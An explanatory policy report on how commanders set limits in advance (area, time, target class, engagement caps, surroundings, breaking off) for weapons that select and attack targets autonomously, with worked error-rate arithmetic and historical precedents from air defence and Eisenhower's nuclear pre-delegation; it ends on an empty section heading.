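# Limits set in advance on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves

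## What does it mean to authorise an attack in advance?

US military policy calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. The definition comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, and other governments have adopted similar ones. People still choose what the weapon may attack, where it may fly and for how long, and they launch it, but they do not approve each attack as it happens. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the missing element as "contemporaneous" human input, a useful term because people do provide input, but earlier.

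Pre-delegation means authorising engagements, on stated conditions, before anyone knows the particular targets. An engagement is one use of force by a weapon against a target. A limit is a condition that a human sets in advance, and the weapon may engage only when that condition is met. A limit can be a geofence, which is a boundary on the map that the weapon must not cross or fire across. It can also be a time window of minutes or hours, or a target class, which is a general kind of object, such as air-defence radars, rather than one chosen radar.

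The practice of authorising attacks in advance is older than the current interest in artificial intelligence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2016), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, found that existing defensive systems against incoming projectiles had a single task and mainly targeted objects and vehicles. Their area and period of operation were bounded, and they had a procedure for switching them off. The ICRC also described missiles and torpedoes that crews fired into an area, where onboard sensors and programming picked the target. Loitering munitions, which fly over an area, wait for a target and destroy themselves in attacking it, were less restricted in time and space.

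The vocabulary is unsettled. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complains that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) points out that autonomy also comes in degrees, and a weapon may steer itself without choosing what to hit. The US terms have the merit of depending mostly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, says that how advanced the technology is matters much less.

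### One engagement, taken apart

An attack has roughly five stages. A sensor detects something, and a person or a program identifies it. The decision whether to attack it follows. The weapon then fires or, if it is a loitering munition, dives. Afterwards somebody assesses what the attack did. The directive lists more specific functions that a machine may perform: acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, alerting an operator to them, ranking the selected targets, timing the shot and guiding the weapon in its last seconds. A weapon in which a machine does all of this still counts as semi-autonomous, as long as an operator decides which targets to engage.

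Suppose a commander wants to clear air-defence radars from a valley before aircraft fly through it at noon. Ordinarily, a sensor picks up a radar at 10.40 and an analyst confirms what it is. The commander checks what is nearby, weighs the likely harm to civilians against the value of the target, and orders the strike. Under pre-delegation, the commander makes these judgements at eight. The staff describe what will count as an air-defence radar, draw the geofence, set a window from nine to noon, and estimate who else will be in the valley during those three hours. Then they launch the weapon. At 10.40 it detects an object that fits the description, checks it against the limits, and attacks.

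| Stage | An operator picks the target | The commander authorises in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A sensor finds an object and staff see the report | The weapon's own sensor finds an object after launch |
| Identify | An analyst judges what this object is | Staff describe the target class beforehand; the weapon compares the object with the description |
| Decide | The commander weighs this attack in these surroundings | The commander weighs every attack the limits would allow; the weapon checks the conditions |
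| Fire | The weapon fires on an order | Launch is the last necessary human act; the weapon times the strike |
| Assess | Staff check the result before ordering another attack | Staff check the result, perhaps after other weapons have struck under the same authority |

Identification and decision change the most. The commander has to forecast which objects may turn up, rather than judge one already in view. If an ambulance parks beside the radar at 10.35, nobody considers it when the weapon attacks at 10.40. The commander had to allow for that possibility when authorising the attack at eight, or set limits that made it unlikely. Assessment still follows each strike but is less useful, because a mistake in the first strike may be discovered only after the fifth.

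Rules of engagement, the orders stating when, where and against whom a force may use weapons, bind the commander in both versions of the mission. Staff can turn only part of these orders into conditions for a machine to check, and that part is called the rules-of-engagement envelope. Software can compare a position with a boundary or a clock with a deadline, but it has a much harder time applying a phrase like "excessive harm to civilians", whose meaning depends on what the attack is for. People have to settle everything outside the envelope before launch.

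### Picking, supervising, activating

A semi-autonomous weapon system is one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The popular name for this is "human in the loop". Fire-and-forget missiles belong in this category because an operator has already chosen the target, even though nobody steers the missile as it homes in after launch.

A supervised weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it, an arrangement known as "human on the loop". The Pentagon's definition requires that the operator be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, which is possible only with a working link and enough time to react.

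An operator can also activate a weapon that will meet its targets later, when nobody is able to intervene. This is called "human out of the loop". Peter Maurer, a former president of the ICRC, explained that the surroundings of such weapons trigger them to fire, rather than their user. Any attack the commander did not rule out at launch remains authorised until the weapon strikes, its time runs out or it fails.

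The Congressional Research Service contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones, while the directive classes supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon. The directive's grouping makes more sense for studying limits, because a supervised weapon also acts on authority given in advance and will fire if the operator does nothing. The operator can stop an attack, but only if the communications link works and there is enough time to intervene.

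### A target and a rule for targets

Choosing a target means judging one object in one place, while choosing a rule means judging every object that might fit a description within the area and time window, including objects the commander has never seen or thought of. In the directive's example, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, which is a specific target group, but choosing a particular model of tank does not count as selecting targets because a model is a general type. An operator who sends a weapon against any tank of that model has therefore chosen a rule, even if the weapon strikes the same tanks that make up the formation.

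The ICRC calls the description a generalised "target profile". The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* explains that the weapon strikes when its sensor readings match the profile, so the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place. A profile can mislead even when the sensors work perfectly. A civilian radar may give off a signal like that of a military one, or a real military radar may match while people whom the profile does not cover are nearby.

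The ICRC (2026) considers authorising attacks in advance a legal difficulty as well as a practical one. It holds that whether an attack is lawful depends on its context, and that the people who plan or carry out the attack must judge this themselves and cannot hand the judgement to a machine. The US position is looser. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, human judgement over the use of force means that people are involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they must control it manually. The two sides disagree about whether judging a whole class of attacks beforehand can count as judging each attack in it.

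How closely a rule specifies a target depends partly on how much time and space it covers. The ICRC (2019) observed that the user's uncertainty grows as the surroundings or the task become more complex and as the weapon gains freedom in time and space. A rule that covers one hilltop for five minutes comes close to naming a target, while a rule that covers a province for a week does not. Some homing missiles are borderline cases because they lock on only after launch. The Pentagon still classes them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only what the operator selected, so the classification depends on how crews use the missile as well as on its design.

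### The reasons for authorising in advance

Some attacks come too fast for a person to approve each shot. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, first seen 15 kilometres away, arrives in 50 seconds. If a dozen arrive together, the crew has about four seconds for each. US policy makes room for this case: supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, and that engage only equipment, do not need senior review, the approval by top Pentagon officials that certain other autonomous weapons require. (The directive neither bans nor allows any particular weapon, as Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, stressed; it sets out which ones need the extra approval.)

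The argument from speed is weaker when no attack is incoming, since a force hunting a parked launcher can often wait for a human to decide. The ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* weighs the military advantage of speed against the risk that force applied faster than humans can control it will escalate a conflict unpredictably. *Operationalising human control*, an article on Grounded Curiosity, a site for military professionals, suggests that autonomous systems may need to run at human speed. It also objects to pre-delegation itself, because human input at an earlier phase cannot replace control while the weapon is in use.

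Another reason to authorise an attack in advance is that the weapon may lose its radio link. Most drones and other uncrewed vehicles depend on a continuous connection to an operator, which jamming, terrain, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut. Most of them then crash or drift off course, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. A weapon authorised before launch to select and attack targets can continue without the link. This reason is weaker when an operator can choose the target before the link fails, because homing missiles can already finish an attack on a chosen target without a radio. Lost links explain why a weapon needs to navigate by itself, but the case for letting it select targets by itself also depends on there being targets that nobody can find before launch.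 Operating without a link can also be dangerous, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists action without communications, and faster than a commander can intervene, among the special problems of defence.

Another argument for authorising attacks in advance is the number of people that drone strikes otherwise require. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, by CSIS's count, and a single strike by one first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its camera, takes three to six people. At that rate, a hundred simultaneous strikes would occupy 300 to 600 people. Bondar and Mande conclude that only software can solve this problem. But the crew they describe consists of a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. If software can take over the flying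 and watching while a person still makes that decision, the argument for advance authorisation is weaker, at least until decisions are needed faster than the available commanders can make them.

How much of this applies to weapons already in service depends on how autonomy is defined. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, but later in the same paper they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Under the stricter definition, an autonomous weapon takes a goal, plans its own route, finds the target without satellite navigation and works out how to strike. A munition that circles inside a boundary until it senses a certain type of radar does far less, but it can still meet the directive's definition, and its users must still decide in advance what it may hit.

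### How a limit can fail

If the limits hold, the commander's decision at eight governs what happens at 10.40. If they do not, the result may be an unintended engagement, meaning force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The Pentagon defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the force still meets its objectives, so it does not promise to prevent every one. The question to test is whether limits set in advance can achieve that reduction. A limit can fail because someone chose it badly, because the machine breaks it, or because people relax it.

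If users choose a limit badly, a weapon can attack the wrong target without malfunctioning. The time window may be too long, or the staff may forget that a civilian airfield inside the geofence has a radar, which a radar-seeking weapon could attack. Testing whether the weapon obeys its instructions will not reveal these errors, because they are in the instructions.

A machine can also break a sound limit. False navigation signals may make a weapon compute a position inside the geofence when it is outside. The Pentagon's list of causes of failure includes software errors, jamming, cyber-attacks and decoys. But a weapon that strikes a decoy that gives off the signal in the profile has kept its limit, and the fault lies with whoever thought the signal was enough. A trained controller is a control program whose behaviour engineers obtained from data or simulated trials instead of writing it as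 rules, so it may contain no line of code that states the limit. Engineers can add a runtime filter, separate software that checks each of the controller's actions and blocks or replaces those that would break a limit. Keeping the limit then depends largely on the filter and the sensors that feed it.

People relax limits when they extend the window, widen the target class or waive a review. They may have good reason, as when a commander learns that the valley is empty, but the weapon then operates under conditions that the original judgement did not cover. The policy that sets the limits can also come under pressure. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, as part of a drive to adopt military AI faster. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Pentagon to ask what would offset the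 risks if the revision shortened testing or curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The new version had not appeared by late September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language news report that relays the Washington Post.

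## What limits can be set, and what does each one control?

Governments agree more readily on what to limit than on whether the limits should be legally binding. A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty on arms with indiscriminate or needlessly cruel effects. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, proposes that states restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that a weapon may carry out by itself. The group had recommended much the same in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a later draft from June 2026 and a final report. In November 2026 governments gave themselves two years to develop an instrument but left open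 whether it would be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

A limit works only if the weapon can measure what the limit refers to. Staff have to turn "stay in the valley" into coordinates. For "do not fire near people", they have to set a distance in metres, and the weapon needs a sensor that can detect people. These measurements range from easy to nearly impossible.

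### Area and time

Staff express an area limit as a geofence, sometimes with a maximum and minimum altitude, and can exclude the area around a hospital or a refugee camp. To apply the limit, the weapon needs its own position, usually from satellite navigation, and the object's position, which its software calculates from the object's direction and distance. A one-degree error in direction misplaces an object two kilometres away by about 35 metres, and any error in the weapon's own position adds to that. Staff can allow for these errors by drawing the geofence well inside the area the commander has assessed.

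A limit on area mainly controls how many objects the weapon can encounter. A circle with a radius of ten kilometres covers four times as much ground as one with a radius of five, and probably holds about four times the traffic. The limit does not protect a civilian truck inside the area, and it only partly protects a house just outside, because blast and fragments can cross the boundary.

A weapon can check a time window much more easily, since it needs only a clock. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by about a second a day and needs no outside signal. Staff have to specify whether the decision to attack or the impact must come before the window closes. If it closes at noon, a munition that starts its dive ten seconds earlier may strike after the window has closed. The window controls how many objects pass the sensor and how old the commander's judgement can become, but it cannot prevent a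 mistake while it is open.

### Target class

Staff define a target class by describing features that a sensor can detect, such as a radio signal with a certain frequency and rhythm, a shape in a camera image or a pattern of heat. Software compares each reading with the description and calculates a class score, for example between 0 and 1, that measures how well they match. The weapon may attack only if the score is above a threshold. Objects that score 0.95 are not necessarily real targets 95% of the time, because that percentage also depends on how many similar-looking objects are nearby.

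Limiting the weapon to a single model of radar, instead of any air-defence radar, rules out many lookalikes, but the commander has still chosen a rule rather than a specific target. The chair of the UN expert group made the same distinction in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

The class limit cannot prevent an attack on an object that fits the description but that a person would have spared. A truck whose crew is surrendering may look the same to the sensor as one whose crew is fighting. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, considers programming the weapon to hold its fire when it detects a white flag. This would help in the case the programmers foresaw, but the user would still be unable to hold back for a reason nobody had foreseen.

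### Number of engagements

A cap on the number of engagements requires only a way to count them. A loitering munition destroys itself in its first attack, so the crew limits the number of attacks by limiting how many munitions it launches. For a gun, or a drone that carries several bombs, the software has to keep count, and staff must decide whether a second shot at the same object counts as another engagement. Weapons that share a cap also need a working communications link to keep a common count.

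A cap on the number of attacks limits how many times a weapon can repeat a mistake. It also lets staff check the results: if the weapon has to stop after two attacks, they can look at what it hit before they authorise more. But even the first attack may hit the wrong target, and a single strike on a fuel depot can do more harm than ten on isolated vehicles.

### Surroundings

According to the ICRC, militaries have used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent or excluded and often under human supervision. It warns that militaries are loosening the constraints on where and against which targets they use these weapons.

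A commander can make sure before launch that the target's surroundings are empty, by choosing open sea or closing a road. Staff can also set a condition for the weapon to check at the moment of attack, such as no person within 100 metres or no building from the protected list within 300 metres. The first method relies on information that may be hours old. The second requires a sensor to confirm that something is absent, which is harder than detecting something that is present. Suppose a camera detects a person in the open 95% of the time and misses people independently of one another. It will miss all three people in a field only once in 8,000 times, but it will miss them every time if they are inside a house.

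This is probably the weakest of the limits, and civilians need it most. In 2020 SIPRI and the ICRC concluded that militaries could use unsupervised weapons safely and reliably only in a restricted set of situations. The surroundings had to be known in advance, and highly predictable or controllable. The fighting also had to be unambiguous, or leave the enemy no chance to use decoys. Image recognition has improved much since then, so their account of the technology is dated. But they argued that unpredictability would remain a problem however capable the systems became, and a better camera still cannot see through a roof. A check of the surroundings also cannot catch harm that arrives later, for instance when an attack destroys a generator that powers both a radar and a clinic.

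### Breaking off

Staff also set conditions under which the weapon must abandon an attack or the whole mission. It may have to do so if the object drives out of the area, the object's class score drops, a person comes into view, or the weapon's navigation becomes too uncertain. To check these conditions, the weapon has to repeat its earlier measurements during the approach and monitor its own state. The Department of Defense requires engagements to stay within a time frame, an area and other constraints that match the intentions of commanders and operators. If a weapon cannot do that, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. A weapon without a radio link cannot get that input, so it must end the engagement.

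Afterwards, the weapon can return, land, disarm itself or blow up over empty ground. In its draft, the GGE on LAWS asked states to ensure timely deactivation "and/or" build in a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. Under that wording, a weapon that nobody can recall would still be acceptable if it disarmed itself.

A weapon also reaches a point after which it can no longer break off its attack. A munition diving at 50 metres a second covers its last 200 metres in four seconds. If it needs two seconds to turn away, no condition for breaking off can protect somebody who steps out from behind the target one second before impact.

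All of these limits work only if the weapon cannot change them. The GGE on LAWS wanted states to ensure that a system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. "Significantly" is open to interpretation. Replanning a route around a storm seems harmless, but lowering the threshold for classifying an object as a target after two hours without a match would change what the commander authorised. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said in September 2026 that it read the group's final text as permitting autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human had already authorised.

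### The combined rule

The weapon may attack only when every condition holds at once. If P stands for position, T for time, C for class score, N for the number of attacks so far and S for surroundings, the rule is:

**engage only if P ∧ T ∧ C ∧ N ∧ S**

The symbol ∧ means "and", so one failed check is enough to forbid the attack. A missing measurement has to count as a failed check, because otherwise a weapon with a broken camera would treat every street as empty.

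A rule that combines five checks is only as reliable as the least reliable one. Suppose the position check wrongly passes once in 10,000 cases, the clock and the counter each once in a million, the class check once in 200 and the surroundings check once in 20. If an ambulance is parked beside a genuine radar that is inside the area and the time window, the other four conditions hold, so only the surroundings check can stop the attack, and it will fail one time in 20. Making the geofence ten times as accurate would not reduce that risk. Whenever a situation breaks exactly one condition, only the check on that condition can stop the attack, so the risk is highest when that check is the least reliable.

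When a situation breaks two conditions, one check can still stop the attack if the other fails. If the two checks' errors were independent, a civilian truck outside the area would pass both the class check and the position check about once in two million cases. In practice, errors may share a cause. A weapon with a false position can misjudge which side of the geofence it is on and also look up the wrong part of its map of protected buildings, so both checks fail.

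Extra conditions also make the weapon miss more legitimate targets. If a legitimate target has a 98% chance of passing each of five checks, and the errors are independent, it will pass all five only about 90% of the time. A commander who loses about one legitimate attack in ten this way has a reason to drop a condition.

### Four launchers and 400 civilian vehicles

The class check deserves a closer look, because a small error rate can produce a large share of wrong attacks. Suppose a commander authorises attacks on missile launchers in an area of 100 square kilometres. It contains four launchers and 400 civilian vehicles. The software examines each of them once, recognises a launcher 90% of the time, and mistakes a civilian vehicle for a launcher 0.5% of the time. (These numbers are invented and describe no actual weapon.)

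The expected number of correct attacks is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6, and the expected number of attacks on civilian vehicles is 400 × 0.005 = 2. About 36% of the 5.6 expected attacks are therefore on civilian vehicles, even though the software classifies 99.5% of civilian vehicles correctly.

The reason is that there are a hundred civilian vehicles for every launcher. If R is the number of real targets, d the rate at which the software detects them, V the number of civilian vehicles and f the rate at which it misclassifies them, then:

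**share of wrong attacks = Vf / (Vf + Rd)**

To bring the share down to 5% in the same area, engineers would have to cut the misclassification rate from 0.5% to about 0.05% without losing any detections. The same software would perform far better in a desert with four launchers and ten trucks, so a commander can learn little from a desert test about how it would perform in a suburb.

A smaller area lowers the share of wrong attacks if the commander knows which part to cut. If the area is halved but still holds all four launchers and only 200 civilian vehicles, the expected number of wrong attacks falls to 1, or about 22% of the total. If the cut also leaves out two of the launchers, there are 1.8 right attacks for each wrong one, and the share of wrong attacks is back at 36%. In the worst case, the launchers left the area overnight, and the weapons make two attacks on average, all on civilian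 vehicles.

The case for authorising attacks in advance is strongest when nobody can find the targets before launch. But a commander who does not know where the launchers are cannot narrow the attack area around them, and may not know whether the area contains any.

A cap limits the damage by ending the mission after a set number of attacks. If the commander allows two attacks in total and the weapons come across the vehicles in random order, the expected number of wrong attacks falls from 2 to about 0.6, but right attacks also fall, from 3.6 to about 1.4. Roughly a third of the attacks are still wrong, slightly less than the 36% without a cap, because the cap cuts short missions with many false matches. The cap can increase the share of wrong attacks if the weapons have to cross a busy road before they reach the launchers. In the extreme case where they examine every civilian vehicle first,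 they use about 1.5 of their two permitted attacks on them on average.

Raising the class threshold reduces the share of attacks that are wrong, but the weapons also miss more launchers. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers detection from 90% to 70% and misclassification from 0.5% to 0.1%. The weapons would then make 2.8 right attacks and 0.4 wrong ones, so 12.5% would be wrong, and they would miss 1.2 launchers instead of 0.4. The benefit depends on how well the scores separate launchers from everything else. If a civilian crane scores higher than a launcher under a camouflage net, raising the threshold excludes the launcher before the crane.

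| Order | Right attacks | Wrong attacks | Share wrong | Launchers not hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6 | 2 | 36% | 0.4 |
| Half the area, all four launchers inside | 3.6 | 1 | 22% | 0.4 |
| Half the area, two launchers inside | 1.8 | 1 | 36% | 2.2 |
| Cap of two attacks, random order | 1.4 | 0.6 | about a third | 2.6 |
| Stricter class threshold | 2.8 | 0.4 | 12.5% | 1.2 |
| Launchers have left the area | 0 | 2 | 100% | none present |

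Which row a commander should prefer depends on what a missed launcher would do. If it could fire on a city that evening, leaving 1.2 launchers instead of 0.4 is a serious danger. The arithmetic shows what the commander accepts by signing the order, but it can't determine how many strikes on civilian vehicles would be justified to reduce that danger.

### How an authorisation ages

The example so far assumes that the 400 vehicles stand still. If another 100 drive into the area every hour, the software examines 700 vehicles in three hours, and the expected number of wrong attacks rises from 2 to 3.5, which is nearly half of all attacks. A longer time window here acts much as a larger area does, by putting more objects in front of the sensor, so a commander could offset a longer window with a smaller area.

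The scene the commander assessed also changes over time, and a smaller area cannot offset that. SIPRI and the ICRC noted that hours, days, weeks or even months could pass between activating an autonomous weapon and its use of force.

In the earlier valley example, the commander authorised attacks at eight, for a window from nine to noon. The judgement relied on the road past the radar being empty. Suppose such a road stays empty for six hours on average and traffic is equally likely to return at any moment. The probability that it is still empty after *t* hours is then e^(−*t*/6). If the staff photographed the road at eight, the probability is 64% when the weapon strikes at 10.40 and 51% at noon. If they photographed it at six, the figures are 46% and 37%. The probability therefore depends on how long ago the staff observed the road, even if the commander gave the order later.

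Real traffic does not follow such a simple curve, and facts go out of date at very different speeds. A hill stays where it is, a radar may move in an hour, and a road can fill in a minute. The time window should be based on the facts that would have changed the commander's decision had they been different, and should suit the one likely to change soonest.

The choice of target class also affects how quickly the information behind an attack goes out of date. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to civilian use before the strike. The bus was a lawful target only while it was being used to carry soldiers. Tanks, military radars and warships are military by nature, so they are much less likely to have become civilian objects by the time a weapon finds them. The ICRC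 wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to such objects, and it objected that the expert group's draft no longer contained the restriction. The proposal is good as far as it goes, but it only helps keep the target's military status from going out of date. Civilians may still have moved close to a tank by the time the weapon strikes.

Renewing the authorisation helps more. Suppose the commander looks at the valley again at nine, ten and eleven, and each time authorises only the next hour. The weapon still examines the same traffic over the same three hours, so the expected number of misclassified vehicles does not change. But no attack relies on an observation more than an hour old, and the probability that the road is still empty never falls below about 85%. The commander has to look again before each renewal, because otherwise attacks would still rely on the earlier observation.

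Renewal requires a radio link or a new launch every hour. If the commander authorised the attacks in advance because the enemy was likely to cut the link, the original window has to be short enough not to need hourly renewal by radio. Staff can also write some of the commander's assumptions into the rule. If the commander assumed no more than 20 vehicles an hour on the road, the weapon can break off when its sensor counts more. This works only for changes the sensor can detect, so it would miss a farmhouse that became a clinic at nine but still looks like a farmhouse at 10.40.

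## How have militaries limited delegated fire before?

Commanders gave advance permission to fire long before weapons could select and attack targets by themselves. An air-defence crew cannot ask a general about every aircraft that appears, so the general tells the crew beforehand what it may shoot at, where, and how certain it must be. Crews could use common sense in situations the orders didn't cover. Engineers later built some of these orders into machines as conditions for firing.

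### Orders for human crews

*JP 3-01*, the US joint doctrine for air and missile defence, states that the Secretary of Defense approves standing rules of engagement. Commanders at every level may add to them, as long as the additions comply with the law and with their superiors' rules. The rules can forbid a pilot to fire at a target beyond visual range or across an international border. Superiors can also give advance permission to cross a border once fighting starts or under specific conditions. Unit commanders always keep the right and the duty to defend their units.

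A weapons control status sets how sure an air-defence unit must be before it fires. Under "weapons hold", the unit may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at aircraft it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at any aircraft it has not identified as friendly. A commander who changes the status from "tight" to "free" therefore allows the unit to fire at aircraft it cannot identify.

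Other tools apply to places and objects:

| Tool | What it delegates or withholds | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Kill box | Lets aircrews attack targets in a block of ground and the airspace above it without coordinating each attack | The commander responsible for the area, after consulting neighbouring forces |
| Restrictive fire area | Allows fire within stated restrictions; anything beyond them needs coordination | The headquarters that set up the area |
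| No-fire area | Withholds all fire, with narrow exceptions such as self-defence | The headquarters that set up the area |
| No-strike list | Withholds named objects, such as hospitals and places of worship | The headquarters that runs the war in that region |

A kill box lets aircrews attack with less coordination, but they must still identify each target and obey the rules of engagement. A machine that treated everything inside the box as a target would follow a much looser rule than the one the commander gave the aircrews.

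Changes to firing limits have to reach whoever is shooting. US forces publish no-fire and restrictive fire areas in airspace control orders. These orders apply for a set period, and staff often modify them when operations are moving fast. A pilot can hear by radio about a new no-fire area or a change in weapons status from "free" to "tight", but a munition without a communications link keeps the limits it had at launch.

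US doctrine divides the decision to fire into three authorities. Identification authority lets a commander classify an unknown contact. Commit authority lets a unit prepare an attack, for example by sending a fighter to intercept. Only engagement authority permits the attack. *JP 3-01* allows the joint force commander, who leads all the services in an operation, to pass down commit authority but keep engagement authority at a higher level, so that a lower headquarters does not escalate the conflict by accident. The same division would suit autonomous weapons, since a commander could let a weapon search and track across a province but attack only in one valley.

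### From orders to machine conditions

Part of identifying aircraft already resembled a computer program. Under procedural identification, an aircraft counts as friendly while it keeps to the agreed route, altitude, heading and timing. If it breaks those rules and nobody has identified it by other means, the weapon's crew may assume it is hostile. US forces arrange such tests in a logic tree that classifies each contact as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown.

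The Aegis system, which connects the radars and missiles of many US and allied warships, uses "doctrine statements", which are if-then rules that the crew prepares before an attack. If a contact has a certain speed, altitude, range and heading, and does not identify itself as friendly, the system can label it hostile, alert an operator or fire. The crew can set a loose condition for an alert and a much stricter one for automatic fire. The captain decides which statements are active. Depending on the mode, the system either waits for an operator's order before firing or fires at any contact that meets the conditions unless somebody stops it.

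Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles, has an automatic mode in which it searches for fast objects closing on the ship, works out whether they could hit it, and fires if so. Patriot, a land-based missile system, also has an automatic mode, in which it engages contacts that meet its criteria unless an operator intervenes. In its semi-automatic mode, the operator gives the order to fire. Crews have more reason to use the automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which arrive quickly and follow a path that no airliner flies.

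A ship's crew may want to fire automatically at anti-ship missiles but never at airliners. Altitude separates the two much better than speed does. Many anti-ship missiles fly at about 250 metres a second, which is also roughly an airliner's cruising speed, but a missile may approach ten metres above the waves while the airliner is at 10,000 metres. If the crew also limits fire to objects that are close and heading towards the ship, very few harmless objects will match. Radar can measure all of these quantities directly, and at sea they are good evidence of an attack.

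US rules allow a unit to defend itself against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, but radar cannot measure intent. An aircraft's course, altitude and transponder signal are only evidence of it. A rescue helicopter may fly low towards a ship, and a damaged friendly aircraft with a dead transponder may head straight for the nearest airfield, as an attacker would. US doctrine requires a procedure for bringing home aircraft that cannot identify themselves, and staff can program a machine to allow for that procedure.

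A condition can also be easy to measure and still be a poor guide to identity. Crews sometimes apply the identity of one aircraft to others flying close to it, which *JP 3-01* compares to "guilt by association". Software can measure the distance between two aircraft accurately, but that does not make the inference safer. Automatic identification saves time when the sky is crowded, at the risk of attacking friendly forces or civilians, or of mistakenly sparing an enemy. Air-defence identification failed when the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

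Proportion is even harder to translate into rules for a machine. Under the US rules, force used in self-defence should be enough to respond decisively, but its nature, duration and scope should not go beyond that. A machine can count its shots, but how many are enough depends on what the attacker is likely to do next. Commanders also have to decide how much risk of error to accept. If many aircraft and cruise missiles attack at once, perhaps with nuclear or chemical warheads, a commander may accept less certain identification to keep any from getting through. A person has to judge whether the raid is serious enough to justify that lower standard, though a machine can then apply it.

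### Eisenhower's advance authorisations

The US government went furthest in delegating fire with its nuclear weapons. President Dwight Eisenhower wanted American forces to be able to respond if a Soviet attack killed him or left no time to consult him. In late 1956 he allowed air-defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory, and in May 1957 he approved broader guidelines. In late 1959 he approved instructions to the commanders of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers, and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic. These dates come from *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), published by the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that obtained the government papers through declassification requests.

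Eisenhower set stricter conditions where a mistake would be more dangerous. Without consulting him, commanders could use nuclear weapons against incoming bombers or submarines about to launch missiles. He considered this "a very much less serious matter" because the explosions would be far from civilians. If the Soviet Union attacked the United States or its forces abroad, a senior commander first had to "make every effort" to reach the president, as far as the survival of his own command allowed. A commander overseas who could not get through, or who faced catastrophic defeat, could use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces. He could not automatically strike Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack. Eisenhower also did not want commanders to pass the authority further down without a president's specific approval, according to the National Security Archive.

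Several of these conditions resemble the limits on an autonomous weapon. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, a draft from February 1957, restricted commanders to the necessary number and size of weapons and the necessary military targets. The authority also had a kind of time limit, since it lapsed once a commander could reach the president or a successor. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* covered cases in which a nuclear attack had "in fact occurred", an approved procedure had authenticated it, and nobody could contact the Joint Chiefs. The Joint Chiefs' *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told that commander to alert bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached the target area.

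Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, describes Eisenhower repeatedly tightening the drafts so that no commander would assume the authority to use nuclear weapons "through accident or misinformation". To rule out a nuclear response to a skirmish, the final text listed large attacks, such as a major assault on an area that major US forces occupied. But commanders still had to judge what counted as "major". Apart from a mention of missiles, the text did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas, so if a conventional invasion had overwhelmed US troops in West Germany, the instructions would have allowed the American commander in Europe to start a nuclear war. That was consistent with the strategy of the time, although Eisenhower had reservations about it.

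In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, about these "decisions-in-advance". He wrote that a commander facing a substantial Russian military action might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative if he could not reach you". (The warning probably comes from a 30 January memorandum on policies that needed review, listed in the State Department's *White House and Interdepartmental Coordination*.) Kennedy left the instructions in force, including during the Berlin crisis of 1961–62 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

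### Conditions for a crisis nobody had seen

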